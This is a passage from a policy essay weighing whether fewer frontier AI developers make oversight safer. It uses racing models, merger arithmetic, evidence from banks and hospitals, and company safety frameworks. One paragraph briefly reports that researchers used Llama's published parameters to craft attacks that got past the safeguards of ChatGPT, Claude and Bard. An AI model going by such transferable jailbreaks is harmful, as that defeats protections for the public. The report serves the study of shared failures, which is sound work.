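This gives 7.8% for 4 developers and 33% for 20. The 33% figure depends on developers with 3 inspectors being as safe as those with 15, which favors the larger industry. If having fewer inspectors raised each developer's yearly risk to 3%, the chance for 20 developers would be 46%.

On the other hand, having few rivals might make firms complacent. Four developers, each with a yearly risk p of a lapse, are as likely to have at least one lapse in a year as 20 developers with a 2% risk each when (1 − p)^4 = 0.98^20, which gives p = 9.6%. Each of the four would have to become almost five times as likely to suffer a lapse before the advantage of having fewer developers disappeared.

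However, competition authorities rarely choose between 4 developers and 20. They are more likely to face a merger that would reduce 5 to 4, where the margin is much smaller. The last column of this table gives the yearly risk per firm at which an industry of 4 would be no safer than the larger one.

| Developers | Inspectors for each | Chance of at least one lapse in a year | Risk per firm that cancels the advantage of having four |
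|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 7.8% | – |
| 5 | 12 | 9.6% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 6 | 18.3% | 4.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 33.2% | 9.6% |

If the merger raised each remaining firm's risk from 2% to just over 2.5%, it would make a lapse more likely overall. Models of AI races often predict that each firm's risk would fall instead, because firms with fewer rivals take more care. The case for the merger depends on which effect is stronger, and the number of inspectors does not show which one is.

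The example also assumes that risk depends on the number of companies, but it may depend on the number of training runs or releases. If four large developers carried out as many dangerous projects as twenty small ones would have, each would have about five times as many chances to go wrong, and the advantage of having fewer developers would disappear even if no one became less careful. Counting companies is more reasonable for theft, since each additional developer is another place from which someone could steal a model.

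Developers also differ in how much risk they pose. If 16 of the 20 were far behind the frontier and each had a 0.2% yearly risk of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse in a year would fall from 33% to 10.7%. The authority could assign 12 inspectors to each of the four leaders and share the remaining 12 among the other 16 developers. But it should not assume that trailing developers are safe because they are smaller, especially if they publish open-weight models, which they cannot recall.

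The weakest assumption is that the authority can have only 60 inspectors. It could give all 20 developers the same attention by hiring another 240. At $300,000 each, they would cost $72 million a year, or about half of one per cent of OpenAI's expected revenue for 2025. That seems a small price for avoiding limits on a whole industry. Recruiting the inspectors would be much harder than paying them, because people who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them are scarce, take years to train, and can earn far more at the companies they would inspect. An advocate of having few developers should therefore rely on the shortage of expertise rather than the shortage of money.

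A government may also find it easier to obtain promises from a few firms. In July 2023 a group of leading developers accepted voluntary safety commitments with the White House's backing, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI then formed the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, neither Musk's SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member of the Forum. Having fewer developers makes it easier to coordinate them, but someone still needs the power to make them all take part.

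### What the public may lose

Vipra and Korinek feared that companies would gain undue influence over regulators, which is known as regulatory capture. They expected this to grow with concentration, because a few firms with a lot of money at stake have strong reasons to lobby. The usual safeguards are to rotate inspectors, publish test results and fund the agency through a levy that companies cannot withhold. These would help, but close inspection can itself encourage capture. Fifteen inspectors who spend a year inside one company will learn much more than three would, but they will also make friends there and perhaps hope for jobs.

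Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, treats capture and stagnation as practically guaranteed in a concentrated market. Frazier's main example is Western Union, which dominated the American telegraph. In the 1880s it charged 38 cents to send ten words, while twenty words cost 25 cents in England. This is good evidence that a monopolist can overcharge and neglect its network, but weaker evidence about how four closely matched AI developers would treat an inspector. Frazier also concedes that having many frontier laboratories may make the worst outcomes more likely, including loss of control over AI and the theft of models.

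Some firms may become too important to discipline. If hospitals, banks and government departments all depend on one developer, a regulator that suspends its service will harm them too, and the developer knows it. With twenty suppliers of similar size, customers could switch to another. But a regulator has milder options, such as fining the company or suspending a new model while leaving the old one in service. There is also some evidence that governments will act against a leading developer. In 2026 the American executive branch placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, because of concerns about their capabilities. The controls lasted 18 days, though, and neither model was yet essential to the country.

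A more technical objection concerns the shared failures that Vipra and Korinek warned of. For example, an attacker who tampers with a model's training data can affect every business that has adapted the model. Having more developers helps only if their models fail in different ways, and often they do not. In 2023 researchers used the published parameters of Meta's Llama to design attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. Distillation probably makes models more alike as well. If twenty developers all copied the same leader's model, customers would still have little protection against a flaw in it.

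An overseer with few developers also has fewer to compare. If one of two laboratories reports far more dangerous behaviour in its models than the other, an inspector cannot easily tell whether its models are worse or its tests are better. With ten laboratories, an outlier is easier to spot. A regulator can partly make up for having few developers by setting them all the same tests. Frazier is more concerned with customers, who can reward safer models only if they have several to choose from. That choice helps when an unsafe model harms its buyer, for instance by leaking a company's files, but buyers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers make weapons.

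Finally, a few companies may acquire too much power over everyone else. Korinek and Vipra warn of an "unprecedented accumulation of power" if one or a few firms come to control AI that can do any cognitive work. Low profits would not remove this danger. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the world economy, but earn margins of only 1% because of intense competition. Such companies would have little market power in the economist's sense, and a competition authority that looked only at prices might find nothing wrong, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful.

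Ribera, who said in September 2026 that competition in AI mitigates risk, also supports AI regulation. On the same occasion, Law360 reported, Ribera raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. That month Ribera also argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). Separately, MLex reported that Ribera described a "worrying trend" of power passing to fewer companies, with free speech and civil rights at risk.

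Ribera's claim is most convincing for risks that come from dependence, because a fifth good model makes Europe less reliant on the other four. It is much less convincing for deliberate misuse, because a fifth model also gives criminals one more to try.

### Regulating the few that exist, or keeping them few

Suppose a fifth company wants to train a frontier model. A government that regulates developers without limiting their number would put the company through the same tests as the other four and hire more inspectors. If the government wanted to keep the number small, it would refuse permission or set terms that no newcomer could meet, even if the company's safety work was excellent.

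The danger of what the few existing developers are building is almost enough to justify regulating them. Regulating them would cost more if there were more of them. To justify keeping their number small, a government has to show that it can do so, that the limit will make a difference for long enough, and that better oversight outweighs regulatory capture, dependence and other harms. It also has to explain why it cannot hire more inspectors instead.

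It is difficult for any one country to keep the number of frontier developers low. If the United States limited itself to four, it could not impose the same limit on laboratories abroad, which are only 4 to 6 months behind. The limit might even help those laboratories by removing American rivals that could have taken their customers.

Vipra and Korinek advise regulating the leading developers and keeping the market open. The regulation might include licences, but their advice sets no limit on the number of developers. The 2024 paper allows that governments may have to sacrifice some competition if AI comes to pose serious dangers. Its example is the publication of open-weight models, which is good for competition but might become too risky. However, a ban on publishing dangerous models would restrict what developers do without requiring that there be fewer of them.

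There is little sign that any government has openly adopted a policy of limiting the number of developers, though Frazier mentions an allegation that the Biden administration considered it. Governments more often decline to help newcomers, which they can justify without a safety argument. Goldstein and Salib doubt that public money for new developers would achieve much, because private investors are already spending so much. Frazier disagrees and wants governments to provide shared computing and data. An official could agree with Goldstein and Salib about public money and still welcome any newcomer that raised its own.

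An overseer who wants only a few points of control may also find them among chip and cloud suppliers. One estimate from February 2024 put Nvidia's share of the market for specialised data-centre chips at 98%. A government could require these suppliers to report very large training runs, and so learn of a new developer early without preventing it from competing. It could use the reports to decide which developers to inspect, but could not tell from them whether the resulting models were safe.

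When two developers defend a merger on the grounds that fewer firms are easier to inspect, they are asking the competition authority to help keep the number of firms low. The authority can reasonably ask what the merger would achieve that a larger inspectorate, paid for by the developers, would not.

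## Predicting how rivalry changes safety spending

Whether a merger between two developers makes an accident less likely depends partly on how much care the remaining firms take. Economists and political scientists have modelled this since at least 2013. Their models show under which assumptions an extra developer is dangerous or useful, but they cannot predict what OpenAI or Google will do next year.

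### A race between unequal teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. A winner that chose a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Cutting corners on safety often changes who wins when µ is low, but rarely does when µ is high, because the teams' capabilities then differ widely.

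A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For companies, enmity is perhaps best read as the share of the value that losers miss out on.

Each team makes its best choice given what the others choose, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. More teams therefore mean less safety. With more rivals, a team wins less often and so is less likely to face the extra danger it creates by lowering safety, but lowering safety still improves its chances of winning by just as much.

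The results change if the teams know more. With enmity at 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

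Adding teams makes a disaster less likely in only one of these cases, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still thought that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and only the runner-up limits how careful it can be. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s, the runner-up would have to choose s − Δ to draw level, and that would also be its chance of success. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level at which the leader's position is secure. Extra teams raise the risk here only because they make a close runner-up more likely.

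A merger can therefore reduce the number of developers and make the race more dangerous. Suppose an industry has an enmity of 0.5, and developers A, B and C have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6. A leads by 0.3, so it chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If B and C merge and reach a capability of 0.9, A's lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster doubles to 80%. If A instead buys B and its own capability stays at 1.0, it leads C by 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to 20%. Both deals leave two developers, but a competition authority would usually worry more about A's purchase because it strengthens the leader. In this model, the purchase is safer because it increases A's lead.

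### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the slightest lead guarantees victory, whereas *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) assumes only that a lead makes victory more likely. The paper is about states developing a dangerous military technology, but the logic carries over to companies. It finds that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more "decisive", meaning that a small lead does more to improve the chance of winning.

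They also found that publishing capabilities can help or harm safety, because rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before catching up if it is fairly weak or the rivalry is only moderate, but it may if it is capable and the rivalry is bitter.

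*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford both performance and safety. A small subsidy can increase the danger, particularly if better performance makes systems harder to make safe. A government that provides cheap computing to help a trailing developer catch up might therefore make the race less safe.

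Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result for large subsidies depends on the prize being fixed. If a dominant developer earned more with every improvement, it would still have a reason to hurry without close rivals.

They also describe a case in which safety and performance do not conflict. Few people would buy a self-driving car that was not both capable and safe, so manufacturers have to make their cars safe in order to compete. Racing models mostly leave out this kind of customer demand for safety.

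### Two small contests

Two invented contests show how much depends on what wins customers. In the corner-cutting contest, n identical developers each choose r, the chance that their model causes an accident. Developer i wins with a probability equal to its share of all the corner-cutting, and an accident then destroys its prize. Its expected payoff, as a fraction of the prize, is:

(r_i / sum of all r) × (1 − r_i)

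Cutting more corners makes a developer more likely to win but also more likely to lose what it has won. When all n developers choose the same r, these effects balance if (n − 1)(1 − r) = n × r, which gives:

r = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)

In the visible-safety contest, buyers can see how safe each model is and divide their spending, V, in proportion to the developers' safety efforts. A unit of effort costs c. Accidents hurt only outsiders, so they do not affect profits. With n developers, the most profitable effort for each is V(n − 1)/(c × n²). The table assumes that V/c is 2.

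| Developers | Corner-cutting: accident risk chosen by each | Visible safety: effort by each | Visible safety: total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.38 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 6 | 45% | 0.28 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 47% | 0.18 | 1.80 |

In both contests, adding a second developer matters far more than adding any later one. It raises the accident risk from zero to 33% in the corner-cutting contest and raises safety effort from zero to its highest level in the visible-safety contest. A merger to monopoly would therefore be the best possible deal for safety in the first contest and the worst in the second.

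A merger that reduced four developers to three would matter much less. Each remaining developer would become slightly more careful in both contests because it would compete for a larger share of the reward for safety. But total effort would fall in the visible-safety contest. That loss would be significant if developers published their safety research and all of them used it, but much smaller if each developer's work protected only its own model.

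The corner-cutting figures also assume that only the winner can cause an accident. If any developer's accident destroyed the prize, each would still choose the same r, but the chance of at least one accident would rise to 56% with two developers and 89% with four.

How much small differences in r affect who wins can matter more than the number of developers. If each developer's chance of winning depended on the square of r, two developers would each choose a risk of 50%. In the original contest, the risk stays below 50% however many developers join.

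The risk developers take also depends on what the loser gets. Suppose any accident destroys everything, but without one the loser still gets half as much as the winner. Two developers would then choose a risk of 14% instead of 33%. Making it easy for customers to use several models might have this effect, because a developer would lose less by coming second in one release.

Neither contest gives developers a reason to care about harm to outsiders. In the visible-safety contest, developers would make the same effort on safety whether an accident killed a thousand outsiders or none. If buyers could not see safety, developers would make no effort, however many of them competed. In the corner-cutting contest, if accidents hurt only outsiders and two or more developers competed, each would take the maximum risk, because the winner would keep its prize even after an accident.

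### What a single seller would choose

The monopolist in the visible-safety contest makes no effort because its customers spend V whatever it does, but real customers can stop buying. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a monopolist chooses quality based on the customers who are close to leaving, while the value of that quality to the public depends on all customers.

For example, suppose a sole seller charges all 1,000 of its customers the same price. Extra testing would be worth $10 a month to each of 300 hospitals and $1 to each of 700 other customers, a total of $3,700, and would cost $3,000. If the other customers are close to leaving, the seller can raise its price by only $1, which brings in $1,000, so it skips the testing. If instead the hospitals are close to leaving and the others would stay anyway, the seller could raise its price by $10 and would be willing to spend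 up to $10,000 on testing worth $3,700.

A monopolist may therefore provide too little or too much safety even for its own customers, before considering the effects on people who never buy the product. Vipra and Korinek recommend utility-style regulation, which would include safety standards.

### When firms choose how fast to go

Several models from 2026 treat speed as the main choice. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build AI that can match people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. If more firms share the industry's fixed resources, more of those resources go into speed, and the danger rises. This is direct formal support for having fewer developers, but it assumes that total resources are fixed, and a newcomer with its own investors would add to them. Bueno de Mesquita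 and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can improve outcomes in some circumstances, so it matters what kind of developer enters.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though each would expect success to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a firm that left the race would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that if a catastrophe would hurt every player alike, its severity does not affect when they choose to deploy.

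That argument is much weaker if a firm can reduce the danger by slowing down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. Let g be the pace of safety research as a fraction of a firm's top speed. A firm's profits rise at a rate α when it advances at top speed, and fall at a smaller rate β when its rival does.

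If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they prefer to race if the risk of disaster is lower than this. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α, but slowing down is still worthwhile if the risk is higher than that. For example, when α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

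Between the limits, either racing or restraint can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. An agreement would probably be most useful here, because it could change those expectations without having to change the firms' interests. Below the lower limit, the firms would not want to keep an agreement. They might still be endangering everyone else, since the only harm from a disaster that the model includes is lost profit.

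Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the effect of having more laboratories. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least:

N × r + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is now the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of commercial leadership, and π is the value of that leadership as a share of everything the laboratories could gain. The first part grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it adds, and the second grows because each has more rivals to take leadership from.

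With three laboratories, Gan sets the discount rate at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. At these values, the month must reduce the danger by 8.3%. A common rule chosen to maximise the laboratories' joint payoff would require a reduction of only 0.25%, because no laboratory could gain at another's expense.

| Gan's scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
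| Three racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three racing, with a head start worth half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

Halving the value of a head start helps slightly more than removing one of the three laboratories, and a common rule helps far more than either. These comparisons are more useful than the percentages, because Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing on research. If the starting figure is 25% instead, the common rule reduces the chance of catastrophe to 3.8%.

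The model also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, laboratories may slow down as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which cover up to five laboratories.

A requirement to spend more on safety might achieve less than it seems to. If Gan's three laboratories had to devote 25% of their computing to safety instead of 5%, they would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Trager and four co-authors call this risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes their model, in which a safety breakthrough lets firms take bigger risks to outdo their rivals, and this can cancel the whole benefit. But if firms have already reached the highest performance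 they can practically achieve, they can't trade the extra safety for performance, so it reduces the danger.

One firm's restraint also has a limited effect. If one of Gan's three laboratories adopted the slow pace set by the common rule, the other two would slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals may instead speed up if the prize is small compared with what every laboratory would keep by surviving.

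### What rivals can see

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information makes a race more dangerous, because a leader who learns that a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Fudenberg and Koh generally conclude the opposite, because they consider a different kind of information. A leader who learns that a rival has slowed down can more safely slow down too.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay between building a model and releasing it makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace, because one can get further ahead before its rival notices. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could reveal this sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop development for good. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, the race can continue indefinitely. But faster news may not help if firms also doubt that their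 rivals are rational, because each may wait for proof that the other has stopped instead of stopping first.

*Racing to Ruin* also warns against relying on a monopoly. Two rivals always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but the monopolist stops only when the danger outweighs its own further profit. If most of the harm would fall on outsiders, the monopolist may stop much too late.

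### Questions to ask of a real market

An analyst can use these models by finding out which assumptions fit the market. The answers may differ between hazards, so it is better to consider leaks of customer data separately from help with weapons.

1. **Can buyers tell which model is safer, and do they care?** Contracts that require particular tests are good evidence, as are customers who left after an incident. Advertising about safety is weaker evidence.

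2. **Who would pay for an accident?** The analyst can look at liability, insurance and whether one developer's accident would reduce sales for all of them. If strangers would bear nearly all the harm, changing the number of developers is a poor substitute for making the developer pay or setting a rule.

3. **How would the deal change the leader's margin?** A merger of two followers may create a stronger challenger, while a purchase by the leader may remove one. The firms' plans for combining staff and computing are more informative here than their market shares.

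4. **What does coming second cost?** Past launches can show how much revenue moved to the new leader and whether it came back when the others caught up. Internal documents may also show whether managers shortened testing because of a rival's launch date.

5. **Would the merged firm run fewer dangerous projects?** If it kept both companies' training programmes, the merger would remove a competitor but perhaps not a source of accidents. If it closed one, the analyst should ask where the staff would go, since they might start another laboratory.

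6. **Would rivals notice if one of them slowed down?** If they would, the firms may be able to show restraint without merging. If they would not, outside inspection of unreleased models might do more for safety than removing one competitor.

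## Checking the predictions against evidence

Nobody has measured how the number of frontier developers affects the safety of their models. Economists have had more success studying competition among banks, hospitals and vehicle inspection stations, because they could compare many local markets, or one market before and after a change in the law. The effects they found differ in direction, mostly as the economic models predict. There is less evidence from AI, and it consists largely of what a handful of companies have promised and done.

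### Banks with something to lose

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), the economist Michael Keeley tried to explain why so many American banks had begun to fail. For decades, legal limits on new banks and branches had protected existing banks from competition, which made a banking licence valuable. A bank that failed would lose its licence. As states relaxed the limits, licences lost value and owners had less reason to be careful. Depositors did little to restrain them, because the government insured most deposits.

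Keeley treated a high market value relative to book value as a sign of market power. Large banking groups with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large, uninsured deposits, which suggests that investors considered them safer. This pattern resembles the corner-cutting contest, where an accident destroys the firm's own prize and rivalry leaves each firm with less to lose.

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò objected in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this line of argument overlooks borrowers. A bank with few rivals charges more for loans, and borrowers who owe more interest take bigger gambles to repay it. That paper was theoretical, but in 2006 they and Abu Jalal tested the idea on about 2,500 American banks and a larger group from 134 countries. They found that banks in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. The racing models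 have no equivalent of these borrowers. In AI, the equivalent might be customers who switch to a free model without safeguards when a well-guarded one is expensive.

Keeley's reasoning suggests that a leading AI developer should be careful even when rivals are close behind. Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A serious accident could destroy much of that value, but so could falling behind.

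### Hospitals with fixed and free prices

Hospital studies provide the closest evidence on what happens when firms compete on safety that customers can see. In *Is Hospital Competition Socially Wasteful?* (2000), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans who had had heart attacks. Medicare, the public insurer, paid for their treatment at set prices. In 1991, patients in the least competitive areas were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to die within a year than those in the most competitive areas.

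In 2006 England's National Health Service began to let patients choose among hospitals that all received the same fixed price. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper compared death rates before and after the change and found that they fell more at hospitals with more rivals nearby, without extra spending.

In the 1990s, English hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought their services. Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage (2008) found that heart-attack deaths rose and waiting times fell where hospitals faced more competition. Buyers could easily see waiting times but knew little about death rates, so hospitals apparently shortened waits in ways that raised death rates.

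Competition under fixed prices does not always improve quality. Gautam Gowrisankaran and Robert Town (2003) found that in southern California, competition for Medicare patients was associated with higher death rates, perhaps because Medicare paid too little to make those patients worth attracting. Critics of the English research pointed out that people rarely choose a hospital during a heart attack. The researchers had to assume that heart attack deaths reflected the quality of the hospital as a whole.

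AI developers set their own prices, and customers can judge a model's speed and ability far more easily than its safety. In both respects, developers resemble the English hospitals of the 1990s more than those after 2006. Large companies that insist on seeing test results before they buy are an exception, and competition for such customers may well improve safety.

### Inspectors who need customers

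In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more rivals nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

The state restricted what stations could charge, so they, like the hospitals, had to compete on something other than price. But a car owner wants to pass the test, and the dirty air harms everyone else. Competing stations gave customers more of what they valued, which was leniency. This matches the case in the models where buyers do not value safety and outsiders bear the harm. An AI developer is in a similar position when its customers complain about refusals that protect other people.

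The comparison is even closer for outside testers. If developers choose and pay the firms that evaluate their models, a strict tester may lose business to a lenient one. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a related argument about evaluators who work inside AI companies, comparing them to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Karpf argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires the banks to accept them.

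### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Several AI developers have written rivalry into their own safety frameworks, the published policies that describe how they will test and control dangerous models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk of a model compared with competitors' models. The clearest examples are these:

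| Developer | Date | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| Anthropic | October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Make its safeguards depend on whether others adopt similar ones (it deleted this line in September 2025) |
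| OpenAI | April 2025 | Adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, while staying more protective than that rival |

Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned that if a dangerous model is already available, strict safeguards on a second one achieve little. Whether that is true depends on the danger. Suppose four developers have equally popular chatbots, and each chatbot contributes to 100 cases of serious self-harm a year with good safeguards or 1,000 with poor ones. If one developer relaxes its safeguards, the total rises from 400 to 1,300. If the other three follow, it rises to 4,000. But a criminal who wants help with a weapon will look for the weakest model, so most of the harm comes once one developer relaxes its safeguards, and less is added if the other three follow.

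Williams and colleagues warn that, even for weapons, someone could combine models with slightly different abilities. A developer also has to judge a rival's model and safeguards from outside, yet Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Mistakes could compound. Five successive adjustments that each increased the risk by an apparently tolerable 10% would increase it by 61% in total.

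A clause like this shows that managers expected rivals' conduct to matter and wanted to be able to respond. It permits the company to relax its safeguards, but it is not evidence that the company has done so.

### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic had implied that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this position in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The company said that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it added that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

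Anthropic kept some promises unconditional, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but others now depended on what competitors did. It said it would delay development as needed if it had a clear lead, or if all its close competitors had strong safety measures that it did not yet match. If a single competitor adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a "significant effort" to catch up but would not necessarily delay development.

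The change was smaller than it looked, because the 2024 clause had already made every commitment conditional in principle. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones, which it strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft by foreign governments, for instance, became a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred candour to a promise the company would not keep.

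This is probably the best direct evidence that rivalry weakens safety commitments, since the company itself gave rivalry as the reason, but it is still a company's account of its own motives. Anthropic also had a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive measures, which gave the company an incentive not to admit it. A developer with no rivals would have had the same incentive. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

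### Testing time and safety grades

There is little public data on how long developers test their models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models, compared with months for earlier ones, and its sources blamed pressure to release quickly. But OpenAI was expanding its automated tests to keep up with more frequent updates, according to AI News. A week of automated testing might find more problems than a month of manual work, so testing time alone is a poor measure of how well a model was tested.

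*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group The Midas Project, reports a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with a launch. It alleges that when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the model's "High" rating for cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under OpenAI's own framework. A case like this fits the racing models, but a group looking for broken promises will find few launches that companies quietly postponed.

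For the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, in late 2025, only Meta improved, from D to D+. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell, and the other three kept their grades. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors.

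The decline is less clear than it looks from the letter grades. OpenAI's C is a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that counts as a C+, and the institute added indicators on military use and safety incidents between the two editions. The experts relied mainly on what companies disclose, so they could not always tell a secretive company from a careless one, and could not assess what companies spend to protect their models from theft. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the experts share the institute's strong concerns about advanced AI. Mistral complained that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

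The differences between companies are more informative than the changes over time. All nine sell AI in roughly the same worldwide market, yet their grades range from C+ to F, so the number of rivals cannot be the main reason for the gap. The leaders score best, as some racing models predict, but they also have more money and staff and attract more scrutiny.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that rivalry can also improve safety. In a "race to the top", one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. His main evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) comes from recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

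In the visible-safety contest, these recruits take the place of buyers who can tell which developer is safer. This is plausible because an experienced researcher can judge a laboratory better than most customers can. The mechanism also depends on rivals, since a monopolist cannot lose recruits to another laboratory. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and interest in a practice does not show that a company adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that candidates may praise a practice to help them get hired at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance.

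Safety frameworks are a better test, because outsiders can see who adopted one and when. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Their contents also overlap. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine companies' policies.

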